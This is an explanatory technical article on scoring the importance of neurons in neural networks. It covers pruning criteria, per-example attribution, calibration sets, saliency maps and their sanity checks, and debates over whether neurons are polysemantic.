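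Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from around 1990, treats the average gradient as uninformative and uses second derivatives instead. It scores a weight by ½ × *H* × θ², where *H* is the rate at which the weight's gradient changes. The 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues keeps the first-order product but takes its absolute value on each example before averaging. If the products follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, this average is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the score measures how widely a unit's estimated effects vary between inputs. In their implementation, this score was 30 times as fast to compute as Optimal Brain Damage.

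SNIP averages gradients before taking the absolute value, so T would score about 0. This is less of a problem before training, when Lee and colleagues prune, because average gradients are still far from 0. They used a single batch of 100 handwritten digits or 128 small photographs. On a fully trained network, the same formula would give little information about neurons like T.

Squaring batch averages gives a result in between. In batches of 256, T's expected score drops from 4 to 4 / 256 ≈ 0.016, which is still above S's. The 2019 paper reports a correlation of more than 93% between its scores and the measured effects of removing filters from ImageNet networks. But it also notes that summing the products for a large group of weights before squaring can give a very low correlation, because the average gradients are close to 0 after training.

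Some neurons raise the loss on average, so deleting them would lower it. Pruning by signed score removes these neurons first, while pruning by absolute score may keep them. Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy with absolute scores in their experiments. For a single answer, both the size and the sign of the score are useful, because a neuron that pushed strongly against "Austin" should be listed along with its sign.

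### Rankings that change with the data

Global criteria that use activations or gradients need a sample of inputs, called the calibration set. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), how well pruning works depends partly on the choice of this set, along with the criterion and the share deleted from each layer.

A small set of inputs may never activate R. If each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of activating R, a set of 128 has an 88% chance of never activating it, and every data-based criterion then gives R a score of 0. A set needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that activates R.

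A global score depends on the kind of text used to compute it, so a larger sample of the same kind doesn't solve the whole problem. GPrune-LLM (Liu et al.) ranked the neurons in each layer on Wikipedia text, then again on a fresh sample of it. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. When the second sample came from the Penn Treebank, a different collection of text, the correlation fell to 0.62. Some neurons kept nearly the same rank and others moved a long way.

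Their method groups neurons partly by how much their ranks change between datasets and learns how many to keep in each group. On Llama 2 7B with half the network deleted, it kept fewer neurons than FLAP in the least stable fifth of the groups (34.9% instead of 43.7%) and more in all the others. Its average accuracy on seven tests was 4.9 points higher than FLAP's. This approach is sensible for a model that must work on many kinds of text, but someone explaining a particular answer is often looking for neurons whose importance depends on the text.

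The problem may be worse for models trained to reason at length. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) describes such models as more sensitive to pruning and argues for calibration data that reflect the reasoning they produce, rather than general text. *LILA* (2026) avoids depending on a calibration set by using no data. It scores each neuron by comparing the singular values of a weight matrix with and without that neuron. Singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, so the score can't show how often a neuron is active or on which inputs.

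### Choosing neurons again for each input

Sparse activation saves computation by switching off some neurons for the current input without deleting them permanently. Its scores are therefore closer to per-example scores, although the aim is still to find neurons that the model can do without. Goodfire, for instance, chose which weak activations to remove separately at each token, so its result didn't show that 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons could be deleted permanently.

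Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, choose neurons by their estimated effect on the log-probability of the next token. They argue that a × g becomes inaccurate when many neurons are switched off together, because switching off a neuron in one layer changes the scores in later layers. Suppose three neurons in a later layer score 1, 2 and 3, and one must be switched off. The original scores select the first. If switching off an earlier neuron changes the scores to 0.9, 0.4 and 2.5, the second should be switched off instead. Using the original ranking removes a neuron that scores 0.9 rather than one that scores 0.4, an error of 0.5.

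The researchers derive a lower bound of 0 for this error and an upper bound of |a| × √(Σ g²), where the sum covers every neuron in the earlier layer. They add half the upper bound to each neuron's score:

corrected score = a × g + ½ × |a| × √(Σ g²)

In a layer of two neurons with gradients 0.3 and 0.4, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients is 0.5. If the first neuron's activation is 2, its original score is 0.6 and its corrected score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The factor of ½ is based on measurements in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, where errors averaged close to half the bound.

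The proof assumes that switching off one neuron changes all scores in the later layer in the same direction, but in Phi-2 only about 94–95% of them fell. It also assumes that the gradients in the earlier layer stay the same. If they do, switching off one neuron changes that layer's total score by exactly |a × g|, which is 0.6 in the example, not the 1.0 given by the bound. Adding half of |a × g| instead would multiply positive scores by 1.5 and negative ones by 0.5, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The correction therefore affects the ranking only because the bound is looser than the proof's assumptions require.

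The correction favors neurons with large activations. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, and it is usually much larger than any one gradient. In a Phi-2 layer with 10,240 neurons, at most 400 can have a gradient larger than a twentieth of the square root. For the rest, which make up at least 96% of the layer, a × g is at most a tenth of the correction, so the corrected ranking should be close to a ranking by activation size.

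The table shows BLEU scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, with 40% of each model's neurons and attention heads kept for each token. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score used | Llama 3 8B | Phi-2 | Gemma 2B | MobiLlama 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons kept) | 26.5 | 33.9 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Corrected score | 21.7 | 28.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
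| Size of a | 12.0 | 23.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Size of a × g | 6.9 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| a × g with its sign | 3.6 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The corrected score did best on all four models, though only barely on Gemma. Its lead over activation size on Llama and Phi-2 is hard to explain if the two rankings are nearly the same. A difference in how the researchers applied the two scores could explain part of that lead.

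The headline result is that switching off up to 70% of a model's neurons lowers accuracy by less than 5%. This means 5 BLEU points, not 5% of the original score. Llama's loss of 4.9 points in the table is 18% of its score. With 70% of its neurons off, Gemma fell from 10.7 to 5.3, about half. MobiLlama scored only 5.5 to begin with, so it could lose nearly its whole score and stay within 5 points. BLEU is also a rough measure of what changed, because Phi-2 scored higher with 10% of its neurons off (36.7) than with all of them on. The 2024 version of the work compared answers with those of the complete model, which better tests whether the model still behaves the same way.

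Averages also hide failures on particular questions. When asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, a model with 70% of its neurons on gave a fluent answer about fibre and digestion. With 50% on, it produced only a label and a full stop.

The signed product a × g did worse than activation size on all four models, although it explained over three times as many prompts as activation alone in the earlier search for small groups of neurons. That search used only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, while this test switched off the lowest-scoring 60%, and a score that works well for the first task can work badly for the second. Pruning by the signed score starts with the neurons that oppose the likely next token. Each removal should slightly raise that token's log-probability, but removing thousands of neurons at once can take the network far outside the range where the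 gradient is a good guide.

Computing a gradient for every token would also take more computation than it saves. Song and colleagues propose choosing the neurons in advance on a small dataset and training a small network to predict those choices. With 30% of neurons on, Phi-2 took 1.06 seconds for one pass, including loading the model, versus 1.59 seconds for the ordinary version. With 60% on, it took 1.78 seconds, because storing and multiplying sparse matrices adds overhead.

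### Combining a prompt's ranking with the model's

*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025) chooses neurons once per prompt and keeps them while the model generates its answer, which lets a phone hold only those neurons in fast memory. But a short prompt contains little information about which neurons a long answer will need, so GLASS combines two rankings.

The local ranking uses the average size of each neuron's activation on the prompt. The global ranking uses either average activation size or the average of |a × g|, the Taylor criterion again. To avoid choosing a dataset, the researchers measure these averages on text that the model generates from an empty prompt. They rank the neurons in each layer from 1 (least important) to the number of neurons, then combine the ranks:

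GLASS score = (1 − λ) × local rank + λ × global rank

They set λ to 0.5, which gives both ranks equal weight. Ranks avoid the problem of adding activations to estimated changes in loss, which have different units. But they also discard the size of the differences. Suppose a layer has five neurons and can keep two:

| Neuron | Local rank | Global rank | GLASS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 1 | 3 |
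| S | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| U | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| V | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

GLASS keeps S and T and drops R, the most active neuron on this prompt, because R does so little elsewhere. Even if R were 100 times as active as T, its local rank would be only one higher.

The compromise works well on average. Sattarifard and colleagues kept half the neurons in each layer and measured how well the reduced model predicted the full model's answers to short prompts. For Llama 3 8B, perplexity fell from 5.25 with the local ranking alone to 4.03 with GLASS using the Taylor criterion. Results on classification and short answers were about the same with either method, which fits the idea that the global ranking helps mainly when the prompt gives too little information.

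The main exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, whose perplexity rose from 5.08 to 5.54. The researchers suspect that this model tends to write Chinese when given an empty prompt, and that its global ranking therefore came largely from Chinese text, while the test was in English. If so, the calibration problem remains even without an external dataset.

Another test compared the chosen neurons in Llama 3 8B with the neurons most active on separate text. Overlap was measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.53 for the local ranking, 0.51 for the global one and 0.60 for the combination of local and global activation size. Two random halves of a layer would overlap by about 0.33. The local and global rankings therefore carry partly different information. However, the comparison set also came from activations, so this test can't show which neurons the output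 depended on.

### What a low score permits

A low score on one example doesn't justify deleting a neuron permanently. Neuron R scores 0 on 999 of 1,000 inputs, but a rare answer depends on it, and someone who looked only at those 999 would delete it. Averaging over many examples helps only if they include the rare case and the average doesn't cancel or dilute it. Recording each neuron's largest contribution as well as its mean would flag R, but a single misleading gradient could then prevent a useless neuron from being deleted.

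Adding up individual scores can also mispredict the effect of deleting many neurons, because the sum leaves out interactions between them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) shows for single weights that, to first order, a weight's pruning score is the dataset average of its per-example scores, and the predicted effect of deleting a set of weights is the sum of their scores. In the saturated pair described earlier, both neurons score 0, so the sum wrongly predicts that deleting both is harmless.

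Deleting a few units at a time and rescoring the rest reduces this risk. In the 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues usually removed about 2% of the original filters per round because the filters' contributions changed as pruning went on. They also tried every combination of deletions in one layer of 16 filters. When they deleted only a few filters, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly deleting whichever single filter did the least damage.

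A neuron with a low global score can still matter for a given answer. R's mean contribution is a tenth of S's, but on the rare input R contributes 100 times as much as S. A pruned model may give the same answer even if R mattered in the original, because the remaining neurons may compensate for its removal, especially after retraining. Testing whether R mattered for that answer requires scoring and ablating it in the original model, on that input.

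## Why saliency maps answer a different question

A saliency map explains one output on one input, as a per-example neuron score does, but it scores parts of the input instead of neurons. It assigns a number to each pixel of a photograph or each token of a prompt. On the Dallas question, a map might highlight "capital" and "Dallas", but it couldn't highlight "Texas", because that word isn't in the question. Neuron scores can identify the internal parts that carried the evidence, such as the group of "Texas" neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Suppressing those neurons made the model name another state's capital.

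### Scoring pixels and tokens

In 2013, as Shrikumar and colleagues recount, Simonyan and colleagues proposed making a saliency map for an image classifier from the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Let *y* be the target, *x_i* one number in the input and *b_i* its baseline value. The last column applies three common formulas to y = min(x, 1) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

| Method | Score of x_i | Example |
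|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂y/∂x_i | 0 |
| Input times gradient | x_i × ∂y/∂x_i | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂y/∂x_i on the straight path from b to x | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

A language model represents each token as a vector, so a token's score is usually the sum of the scores of the vector's entries. The formulas are the same as those for neurons, applied at the input, and they overshoot and saturate in the same ways.

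Even an accurate saliency map can leave out what the model detected in the highlighted regions. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages. The maps for three photographs all highlighted the eyes, but the network had apparently used large irides to place one person between 3 and 7, the visible white of the eye to place another between 25 and 32, and wrinkles to place the third above 60.

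### The same contributions, added up two ways

Suppose every path from the input to the target runs through one layer of neurons. By the chain rule, the input gradient is then a sum over those neurons:

∂y/∂x = Σ g_j × ∂a_j/∂x

Here *g_j* is the target's gradient with respect to neuron *j*, and ∂a_j/∂x is the neuron's gradient with respect to the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this identity to prove that the conductances in a layer add up to the change in the output.

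In the network y = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) at x = 1, the two neurons have activations of 3 and 2 and output gradients of +1 and −1. Their gradients with respect to x are 3 and 2, so the saliency map shows 1 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 1. Activation times output gradient is +3 for the first neuron and −2 for the second. Removing the first would lower *y* from 1 to −2, and removing the second would raise it to 3. The map's single value of 1 doesn't show that these two contributions partly cancel.

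This network also gives the same output as y = ReLU(x) for every *x*, so all three formulas give both networks the same map. The simpler network has one neuron, which contributes 1. Neuron scores differ between the two networks because they depend on how a network computes its output, while these maps depend only on the output.

With more than one input, information goes missing in both directions. Let

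y = ReLU(3·x1 + x2) − ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

with both inputs equal to 1. Each cell below is the part of *y* that comes from one input through one neuron:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| x2 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The saliency map consists of the row totals and the neuron scores are the column totals. Neither set of totals is enough to work out the cells. (The columns match activation times gradient exactly because these neurons have no bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. With a bias, part of a neuron's score would come from no input at all.)

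A map for a single neuron corresponds to one column. Dhamdhere and colleagues drew such maps by splitting each filter's conductance between pixels, and found one filter that highlighted glare and another that highlighted red areas. Achtibat and colleagues make similar maps with a backward pass that blocks all but one channel in a layer, where a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces. On a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps linked a "red spot" channel to the head and two "dots" channels to the body, and the dotted texture mattered most. The researchers named the channels by looking at example images, so the labels are their interpretation. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same method to a network that makes predictions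 about cell types, which lets the researchers compare what one unit responds to across types.

In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP block, so the scores of one block's neurons needn't add up to the saliency map's total. For example, if y = x + ReLU(2x), the input gradient at x = 1 is 3, but the neuron accounts for only 2 of it.

### Grad-CAM, between a map and a ranking

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score the channels of a layer first and then turn the result into a map. For each channel *k*, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in the grid. It uses that average as the channel's weight:

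α_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂A_k

map at a position = ReLU(Σ α_k × A_k)

where *A_k* is the channel's activation at that position. If two channels have activations of 4 and 2 at one position and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the map shows 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 there. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the grid is only 14 by 14, so the method enlarges it to cover the photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues call the α_k "neuron importance weights". Multiplying each weight by the channel's total activation would give a ranking of channels for that photograph. Grad-CAM adds up the channels instead, so the map can't show which of them produced the 1.5.

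Ranking channels by their contribution to a Grad-CAM map could still go wrong, because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the activations. Suppose a channel has activations of 3 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1. Its average gradient is 0, so it contributes nothing to the map, although activation times gradient is 3 at the first position. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) recommends multiplying activation by gradient at each position before adding.

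The usual tests for maps also differ from those for neuron rankings. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region and checked whether it matched the object in the photograph. The error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the input gradient. This test measures how well a map finds the object, but the network doesn't always rely on the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and fail the test.

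### Channel weights as neuron importance

Two years later, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, used the averaged gradients as a measure of neuron importance, without multiplying by the activation. They wanted a classifier to recognise animals for which it had no training photographs. Using known classes, they learned to predict each channel's importance from a written description of the class or a list of its attributes. They then adjusted the output weights for a new class until its gradients matched the predicted ones.

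The method works because the gradients depend much more on the class than on the photograph. In one layer of a VGG-16 network trained on animal photographs, channel importances computed for 10,000 images had an average rank correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes. The gradients depended so little on the image that random ImageNet photographs worked for fitting the new classes.

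That consistency is a drawback for explaining one photograph. Suppose a channel that detects stripes has a weight of 0.5 for "zebra". If a bush hides the stripes, the channel's activation may be 0 while its weight stays close to 0.5. The averaged gradient would still rank the channel highly, but activation times gradient would give it 0. If the layer feeds directly into the class scores, the averaged gradient gives every photograph the same ranking for a given class, as with the Gradient Short-Circuit detector.

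### Baselines for whole inputs

Integrated gradients need a baseline for the whole input, such as the black image or zero token vectors used for conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that input times gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero. With a black baseline, x_i − b_i is 0 for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assign no attribution to a black cat's fur, even if the network recognised the cat by its colour.

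An average input is rarely a better choice. The average of many photographs is a grey blur, the average of the vectors for "Dallas" and "Oakland" probably matches no word, and sentences of different lengths can't be matched word for word. For DNA, where each position holds one of four letters, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the typical frequency of each letter, which isn't a possible sequence, or several shuffled copies of the real sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

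A population baseline is easier to define for one neuron than for a whole photograph or sentence, because a neuron's activation is a single number. Neuron A's mean was 1, a value it output on 550 of 1,000 tokens. A histogram of a neuron's activations shows when the mean is untypical, as it was for the neuron with peaks at −2 and 2. There is no comparably simple check for a whole photograph or sentence. Researchers still have to choose the population for a neuron's baseline, but they don't have to decide what a neutral photograph should look like.

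### Do maps change when the weights are random?

A saliency map may look convincing but have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change in both tests.

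The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers of the network were randomised.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored signs. With signs, it fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 3 and 5:

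| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gradient | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Random gradient | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Without the signs, both maps show the same bright shape on a blank background.

Later work has weakened several of these conclusions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both have good reason to highlight it. They therefore trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. However, they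 compared example maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the randomisation test to rank methods. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. An accurate map should stay partly the same when the test randomises the upper layers, because a patch of grass that the lower layers don't respond to can't affect the output, whatever weights the upper layers have. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed the input gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

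Recent papers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that maps can stay similar because input structure and activation sizes survive the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing necessary but not sufficient. If passing requires the map to change a lot, however, it isn't necessary either, since Binder and colleagues give good reasons why an accurate map may change only a little.

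### Have neuron scores passed a comparable test?

There seems to be no published test of this kind for per-example neuron scores, and copying the design for maps would not work well. Maps can be compared pixel by pixel because each pixel stays in the same place when the weights change. But after complete randomisation, the role of neuron 270 in layer 19 is unrelated to its old one, so the neuron rankings before and after would differ even if the score were useless.

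A more informative version would randomise only the layers above the neurons, which would change the neurons' gradients but not their activations. The test would have to keep the signs of the scores, for the same reason as with input times gradient. Suppose activations and gradients are independent draws from bell curves centred on 0, and a second set of gradients is unrelated to the first. The two sets of a × g scores then have a correlation of 0. But the logarithms of their absolute values have a correlation of 0.5, only because both sets use the same activations. Subtracting a population mean from the activations doesn't remove this problem, because the deviations stay the same too.

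Ablation is a more demanding test of the scores because it compares them with what the model does. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights is more useful for checking conclusions drawn from a ranking, such as what the neurons represent or whether they form a meaningful group. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper lists several methods, including saliency maps and circuit searches, that have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

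Readable descriptions can fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for larger models. The features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. A clear label such as "active on the word *capital*" is therefore weak evidence that a unit does something the model learned. The study tested autoencoder features rather than neurons, but the same caution applies to any unit labelled from its activations.

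In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) come closer to a control for neuron scores. They ranked neurons in six large models by prompt difference times gradient on 46 tasks and compared the top 0.1% for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, and 3.0% between domains. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the method or the prompts alone produced the finer divisions in the larger models. But GPT-2 is a trained model and far smaller than the others, so this comparison doesn't replace testing the same network with random weights.

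Other studies keep the weights and randomise the choice of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* identifies six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. This is good evidence that the six neurons matter in this model, but it does not show how large an effect the same search would find in a random network.

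In the neuron transfers between prompts in Gemma-2-2B, selection alone could also explain part of the top-ranked neurons' advantage over random ones. Repeating that ranking with random weights in the upper layers would show how much of the advantage comes from selection, without assuming that the effects follow a bell curve.

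## What a highly ranked neuron tells a reader

A ranking produces a list of neuron numbers, such as 2760 in layer 28, and someone then has to work out what those neurons do. They can read the texts on which a neuron is active or look at what it adds to the residual stream. These two methods correspond to the two parts of the score. The deviation measures how far an input moves the neuron from its usual activation, and the texts show what kind of input does this. The gradient depends on what the neuron adds, which is a multiple of its output vector *w*.

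### Describing the input and the output

An activation-based description is a short label, such as "medical abstracts", that a person or a language model writes after reading the passages on which the neuron is most active. Transluce's Monitor uses descriptions of this kind.

Such a label can name the wrong cause. A neuron that is active at the start of "for" loops in Python may respond to loops or just to the word "for". To separate the two, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, also measures the neuron where the word appears outside a loop, such as in a comment, and subtracts that score from the score in loops. If the neuron's average z-score is 3 in loops and 2.5 elsewhere, only 0.5 of its response is specific to loops. Wilam also calculates each neuron's usual range separately for different kinds of token and parts of the prompt, and found that coarser divisions picked out different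 neurons.

The simplest output-based description compares *w* with each token's vector in the model's output layer, but this ignores everything the later layers do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes those layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number in a later vector changes with each number in an earlier one. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one table per layer, which can turn a vector into token scores.

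When the J-lens is applied to *w*, a token's score is roughly the neuron's gradient for that token's logit, averaged over many contexts. Neuron A, with *w* = (0.5, −1), had a gradient of 0.5 when the stream gradient was (0.2, −0.4) and 0 when it was (0.4, 0.2). The average of the two stream gradients is (0.3, −0.1), and its dot product with *w* is 0.25. A neuron's label can therefore include "Austin" even if its gradient for "Austin" is 0 on the given prompt.

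The average can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt it. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each cluster and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but that isn't quite the same task as labelling neurons.

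### The neuron that adds "John"

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how much a description of a neuron's inputs can differ from a description of its output. Judging by its inputs, the neuron seems to combine computer security with the New Testament, but it promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel author. Shone and Dunlap, who studied it at the AI company Anthropic, point out that an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Someone who found the neuron near the top of a ranking for the Gospel question and looked up that description would not learn why it mattered.

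This neuron adds −*w*, so the reader also has to reverse the sign of the J-lens scores for *w*. Otherwise, "John" would look like a token that the neuron suppresses. Even with the right sign, the output label "adds John" is incomplete because it doesn't show what in the prompt caused the neuron to add it.

In their second article, Shone and Dunlap tested whether descriptions are good enough to choose useful neurons. They selected neurons using each neuron's most activating passages, automated description and J-lens readout, with no training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods. These results support using both kinds of description to find neurons related to a topic, but not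 to explain a particular answer.

### Cat faces and car fronts

The main objection to reading neurons is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a neuron like this ranks first, a reader can't tell from its label which of its concepts the network used.

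The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a piano and (1, 1) for a car. Each neuron responds to two concepts, but later layers can distinguish all three by using both activations. This fails if the input contains both a cat and a piano, because the activations are then (1, 1), the same as for a car. Superposition is therefore practical only for concepts that rarely occur together.

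Early attempts to label neurons went badly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, but these captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them (1.7%). The test measured how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, so a neuron like the one for "John" could fail it even if its output were clear.

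Sparse autoencoders were a response to this problem. An SAE computes its features *f* from a vector *x* of the model's activity, then reconstructs *x* from them:

f = ReLU(E · x + b)

x̂ = D · f + c

In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. In the example with two neurons, an SAE could learn separate features for cat, piano and car. A researcher could then use the same kinds of score to rank features instead of neurons.

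One drawback of SAE features is that they belong to a second model that only approximates the first. Wilam takes no side on which unit is better, but notes that researchers can read neurons directly, without a second trained model, and can remove the neurons they identify to test what they do. It is also uncertain whether SAE features make circuits more compact, since Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits.

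### The 90% estimate

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, argued that the field had misread it. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

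Counting poles gives a higher percentage with a single function than counting neurons does. If 90% of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one function at each pole, and those two functions may differ. Poles are still the right unit for a per-example ranking, because the sign of the activation shows which pole was in use.

The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these responses count as one function or several depends partly on the definition. The cutoff can be a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's largest activation, and the two may differ greatly. If a neuron's largest activation is 10 and its 97th percentile is 0.5, a cutoff at that percentile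 includes an activation of 0.6, but a cutoff at half the maximum excludes everything below 5. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered, but these samples were small.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron detects grows in related steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Knowing the steps explains the mixture, but a reader still has to find out which pattern activated the neuron on a given prompt.

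According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces and jets of water from fireboats, while round shapes drive it negative. The report also describes an experiment that cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Under superposition, the ten neurons should have been jumbled, but they were interpretable and just covered broader categories. One combined curve detectors for ten different angles.

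That experiment is less decisive than it sounds. Superposition works for concepts that rarely occur together. Most photographs contain many curves at once, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition in a layer of curve detectors. Rare facts in a language model would be a harder test.

### What the critics dispute

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats polysemanticity as widespread in language models. Its system breaks a neuron's activations into simple components, groups these into distinct meanings and refines the description of each using the neuron's activations. These descriptions correlated with the activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass. Widespread polysemanticity doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% estimate, because the same groups of texts can count as offshoots of one job or as separate meanings.

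In Goodfire's companion study, Tigges and colleagues tried to make the question less subjective by grouping a neuron's activations according to the circuits involved, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and how later ones used its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the others. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

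A language model judge was also given the descriptions and used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge simulated strong activations token by token, the simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable performance loss from ablating the neuron.

Telling activating passages from random text is fairly easy. Even the label "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. And 95% accuracy isn't high for a rare neuron. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, it will flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flags correctly. The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description predicts how active the neuron is at each token, and measures the effect on the model.

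testingthewaters proposes a more demanding standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt. The label "password cracking" fails it on a prompt about John the Ripper, since anyone can see the topic. A "Texas" neuron on the Dallas question does better, because the prompt doesn't mention Texas. testingthewaters would also like to see tests on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

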